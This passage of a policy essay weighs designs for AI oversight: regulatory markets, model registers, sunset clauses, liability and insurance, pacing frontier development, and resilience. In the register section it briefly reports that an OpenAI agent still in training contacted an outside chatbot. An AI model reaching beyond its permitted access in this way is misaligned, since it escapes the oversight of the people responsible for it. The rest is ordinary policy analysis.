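*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company in the field has to hire one. The private regulators write the technical rules, build the testing tools and compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits them and can revoke the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

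To guard against bioweapons, for example, a government could license companies that try to break through a model's safeguards. At first, a group of experts would judge whether a company's testing gave "high confidence" that attackers couldn't use the model to make certain toxins. The group could add precise measures later.

The design spares legislatures from writing and updating technical rules. It also keeps political choices away from industry standards bodies, whose engineers might otherwise decide what counts as discrimination in hiring.

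Companies that operate in several countries could save as well. In Hadfield and Clark's illustration, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each choose which of seven private regulators of facial recognition to license. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three.

Whether a regulatory market simplifies the whole system depends on how many companies there are. If 50 companies each answer to three governments, there are 150 regulatory relationships. If each company instead hired one private regulator, there would be 50 contracts and at most 21 licences for governments to review, or at most 71 relationships in total. With only five companies, the total could rise from 15 to 26. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulatory market for them could add more relationships than it removes.

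Private regulators might also win clients by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of risky mortgage securities and gave those securities top ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They are more encouraged by the private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. But one of those bodies had certified the French company PIP, which was found in 2010 to be filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

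Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses all its business if the government finds that it has failed, and thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators. This threat works only if the government can detect leniency. Suppose leniency would bring a private regulator an extra $20 million in fees, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency would be profitable on average if the chance of losing the licence were below 20%. Although a government can count car crashes, it can't count the attacks that a better test would have prevented, so its own experts would have to examine the private regulators' tests. Much of the cost of checking would then return to the public budget.

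An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a remedy. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. However, random assignment would remove the freedom to choose a regulator, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to drive innovation.

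Some American states are building parts of such a system. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits, and California will bar anyone outside a state register from auditing AI. These auditors mainly check whether companies follow the law and their own safety procedures, so the schemes lack the outcome targets of a regulatory market. Private evaluators also need good tests as much as public ones do, and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to.

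### A register that buyers have to check

In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of advanced models. It would cover models just larger than GPT-4, then the largest available. They chose that threshold because governments didn't know what companies had beyond it, not because they thought danger began there. Developers would disclose information to the government in confidence.

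Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. Developers, including foreign ones, would register to keep their customers, so the state would need fewer inspectors. The register would also work as an off switch, because buyers would have to stop using a model once the government suspended its registration. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status every time a customer's program calls the model.

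Thousands of buyers, rather than the state, pay for the checking. An automatic check costs each of them very little, but the suspension of a model could be expensive. A hospital that relied on the model might have to change how it worked the same day. If every call to a model depended on the register, a fault there could also stop all the models at once, which is the kind of tight coupling that worried Perrow.

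Requiring buyers to check that a model is registered doesn't cover models that have no buyers. The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, for example, was still in training, so no customer would have checked its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether companies should have to check models they download and run themselves. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues questioned whether registration, disclosure, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. Hadfield's answer is to keep the required disclosures to a minimum.

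### One international body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international AI organization with a collection of separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body can reduce the work of coordination. Ten separate bodies each need their own staff and meetings, and there are 45 pairs of them that might need to keep their rules consistent. Hundreds of overlapping environmental treaties have created this problem, which is hardest on poor countries with few diplomats to send. A central body might also have more political power, and could make it harder for governments to take each issue to whichever forum favours them.

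However, Cihon and his co-authors warned that a central body could be slow and brittle. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997, for instance, but it took effect only in 2005. If an interest group captured the only AI body, countries would have nowhere else to go. Strict rules also put countries off joining, so a central body may have to choose between weak rules and few members. Separate bodies can sometimes divide the work among themselves without anyone in charge.

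They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organized themselves or proved inadequate.

In Tainter's terms, a merger reduces the number of different parts but may increase organization, because every member must accept the same constraints. Arguments between the original bodies continue inside the merged one. Hadfield and Clark prefer not to seek agreement on common rules. They point to an attempt to harmonize medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, and their market would let each country keep its own goals.

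### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Rules accumulate partly because keeping one takes no effort and repealing it takes a lot, and a sunset clause reverses this. However, the reviews take staff time. An AI regulator with 100 rules that each last five years must review 20 a year. If each review takes one person three months, that requires five full-time staff.

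Many American states have tried to limit complexity with sunset laws, which end an agency, or less often a single rule, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 states followed within a few years. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews had taken up a great deal of legislators' time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, with a permanent review staff, and has abolished several dozen agencies since 1977, though it might have closed some of them anyway.

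Idaho provided an accidental test in 2019, when its legislature adjourned without renewing the state's regulations and more than 8,000 pages were about to expire at once. The governor reissued most of them and dropped a substantial number, which suggests that some had survived only because nobody had looked at them. But officials who renew thousands of pages in a few weeks can't review them carefully.

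A limit on the total number of requirements may work better. In 2001 the Canadian province of British Columbia set out to cut its regulatory requirements by a third in three years, and it exceeded the target. The province counted all requirements equally, however, so the total doesn't show whether it dropped the least useful ones.

Expiry dates suit AI rules that depend on short-lived technology, such as a compute threshold or a test that every new model passes. They are riskier for rules against rare disasters, since a rule that has worked for five years may look unnecessary. Expiry dates would also make it easier for companies to get rid of rules they dislike, because they would only have to delay the renewal vote.

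### Liability and insurance

If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to look for precautions themselves, and legislators can write fewer detailed rules. A law can require developers to carry insurance. The insurer then has its own money at stake, so it may inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more.

Michigan used to have a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When the fund closed, tank owners had to rely on private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Insurers had a reason to charge more for tanks that were likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to replace them.

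Liability can also produce wasteful precautions. American service members treated in military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, but their families could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reported in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) that this immunity reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors apparently order some tests mainly to protect themselves in court, and an AI developer might write safety reports for the same reason.

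A more serious problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. Spending $200 million a year to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the developer, even though society would benefit by much more than that.

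Insurance narrows this gap only if insurers will sell it. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress promised another $500 million and capped the industry's liability, which left the public with the rest of the risk.

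Liability also moves work to the courts, and an injured person has to know whom to sue. Hadfield therefore proposes a separate register of AI agents that act in markets, with a person or company answerable for each one. She also considers letting people sue agents directly, in which case the agents would need their own assets or insurance.

### Slowing development

Overseeing AI would also be easier if it changed more slowly. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has seen the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

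In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies and have roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases, and it would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve the next one. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

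In the example of the inspectorate and the growing machine, if the machine's power doubled every two years instead of every year, the inspectorate's budget would have to grow only half as fast. A single delay would postpone the next model without changing the rate of growth.

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will also voluntarily wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It estimates that a 14-day wait before each improvement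 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm the group's estimates.

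Even a short wait could help if evaluators used it well, but some evaluations take longer. People attempting a four-week task to set a baseline for a new model would be only halfway through when a 14-day wait ended.

Critics attack the proposals from opposite sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible for mandatory audits and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which applies only to much stronger models and so mainly restrains whoever is ahead.

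In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay on the grounds that the industry can't restrain itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter about the article, Karpf added that bank examiners are effective because the government can punish banks, whereas Anthropic had invited its own monitors. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection because it would give the government power to block models, but Congress would have to pass it.

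Others think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, also calls for an international effort, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Such an agreement would need inspectors and ways to detect cheating, so using pacing to ease the burden on existing layers of oversight could require adding another.

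### Preparing society to absorb failures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on controlling the models themselves. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. They favour a broad range of defences and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it.

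A water company, for example, could keep manual controls that work when its software fails. The controls would help whether the cause was a misbehaving model, a human hacker or an ordinary bug, so the company wouldn't need to predict which. The bacterium similarly escapes many poisons by moving away from all of them. Manual controls would also reduce the amount of checking needed, because the company's safety would no longer depend entirely on an evaluator finding every fault in a model.

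The cost moves to the many organizations that have to prepare. If 50,000 water systems each spent $20,000 a year on manual controls and on training people to use them, the total would be $1 billion a year, none of which would appear in an AI regulator's budget. Small utilities may skip the work, since years can pass without an emergency. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American infrastructure is already adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

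Resilience can also add complexity, because backups need maintenance and may interact with the systems they protect. And it helps only with failures that leave someone able to recover. Lifland's priority is to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to build it safely. Manual controls at a water company would be of little use if such an AI did threaten humanity's existence.

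### Which designs remove complexity

| Design | Cost it lowers | Where the cost may reappear | Main effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Writing and updating technical rules | Government checks on private regulators | Moves it to licensed companies |
| Model register | Finding out what companies have built | Buyers' checks and sudden suspensions | Moves part of it to buyers |
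| Central international body | Coordination between separate bodies | Slow negotiations inside the new body | Removes some parts but may add constraints |
| Expiry dates | Keeping obsolete rules | Regular reviews | Removes it if reviewers let rules lapse |
| Liability and insurance | Writing detailed rules in advance | Courts, insurers and uninsured victims | Moves it to companies and courts |
| Pacing | Keeping up with new models | Delayed benefits and enforcement | Buys time |
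| Resilience | Having to catch every fault in advance | Utilities, hospitals and other users | Moves it to the places where harm would occur |

Shifting a burden can be worthwhile if whoever takes it on can handle it better. An insurer that covers thousands of fuel tanks learns which ones leak, and a water company knows its own pumps better than any AI regulator does. A hospital is badly placed to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so Hadfield would ask it only to check a register.
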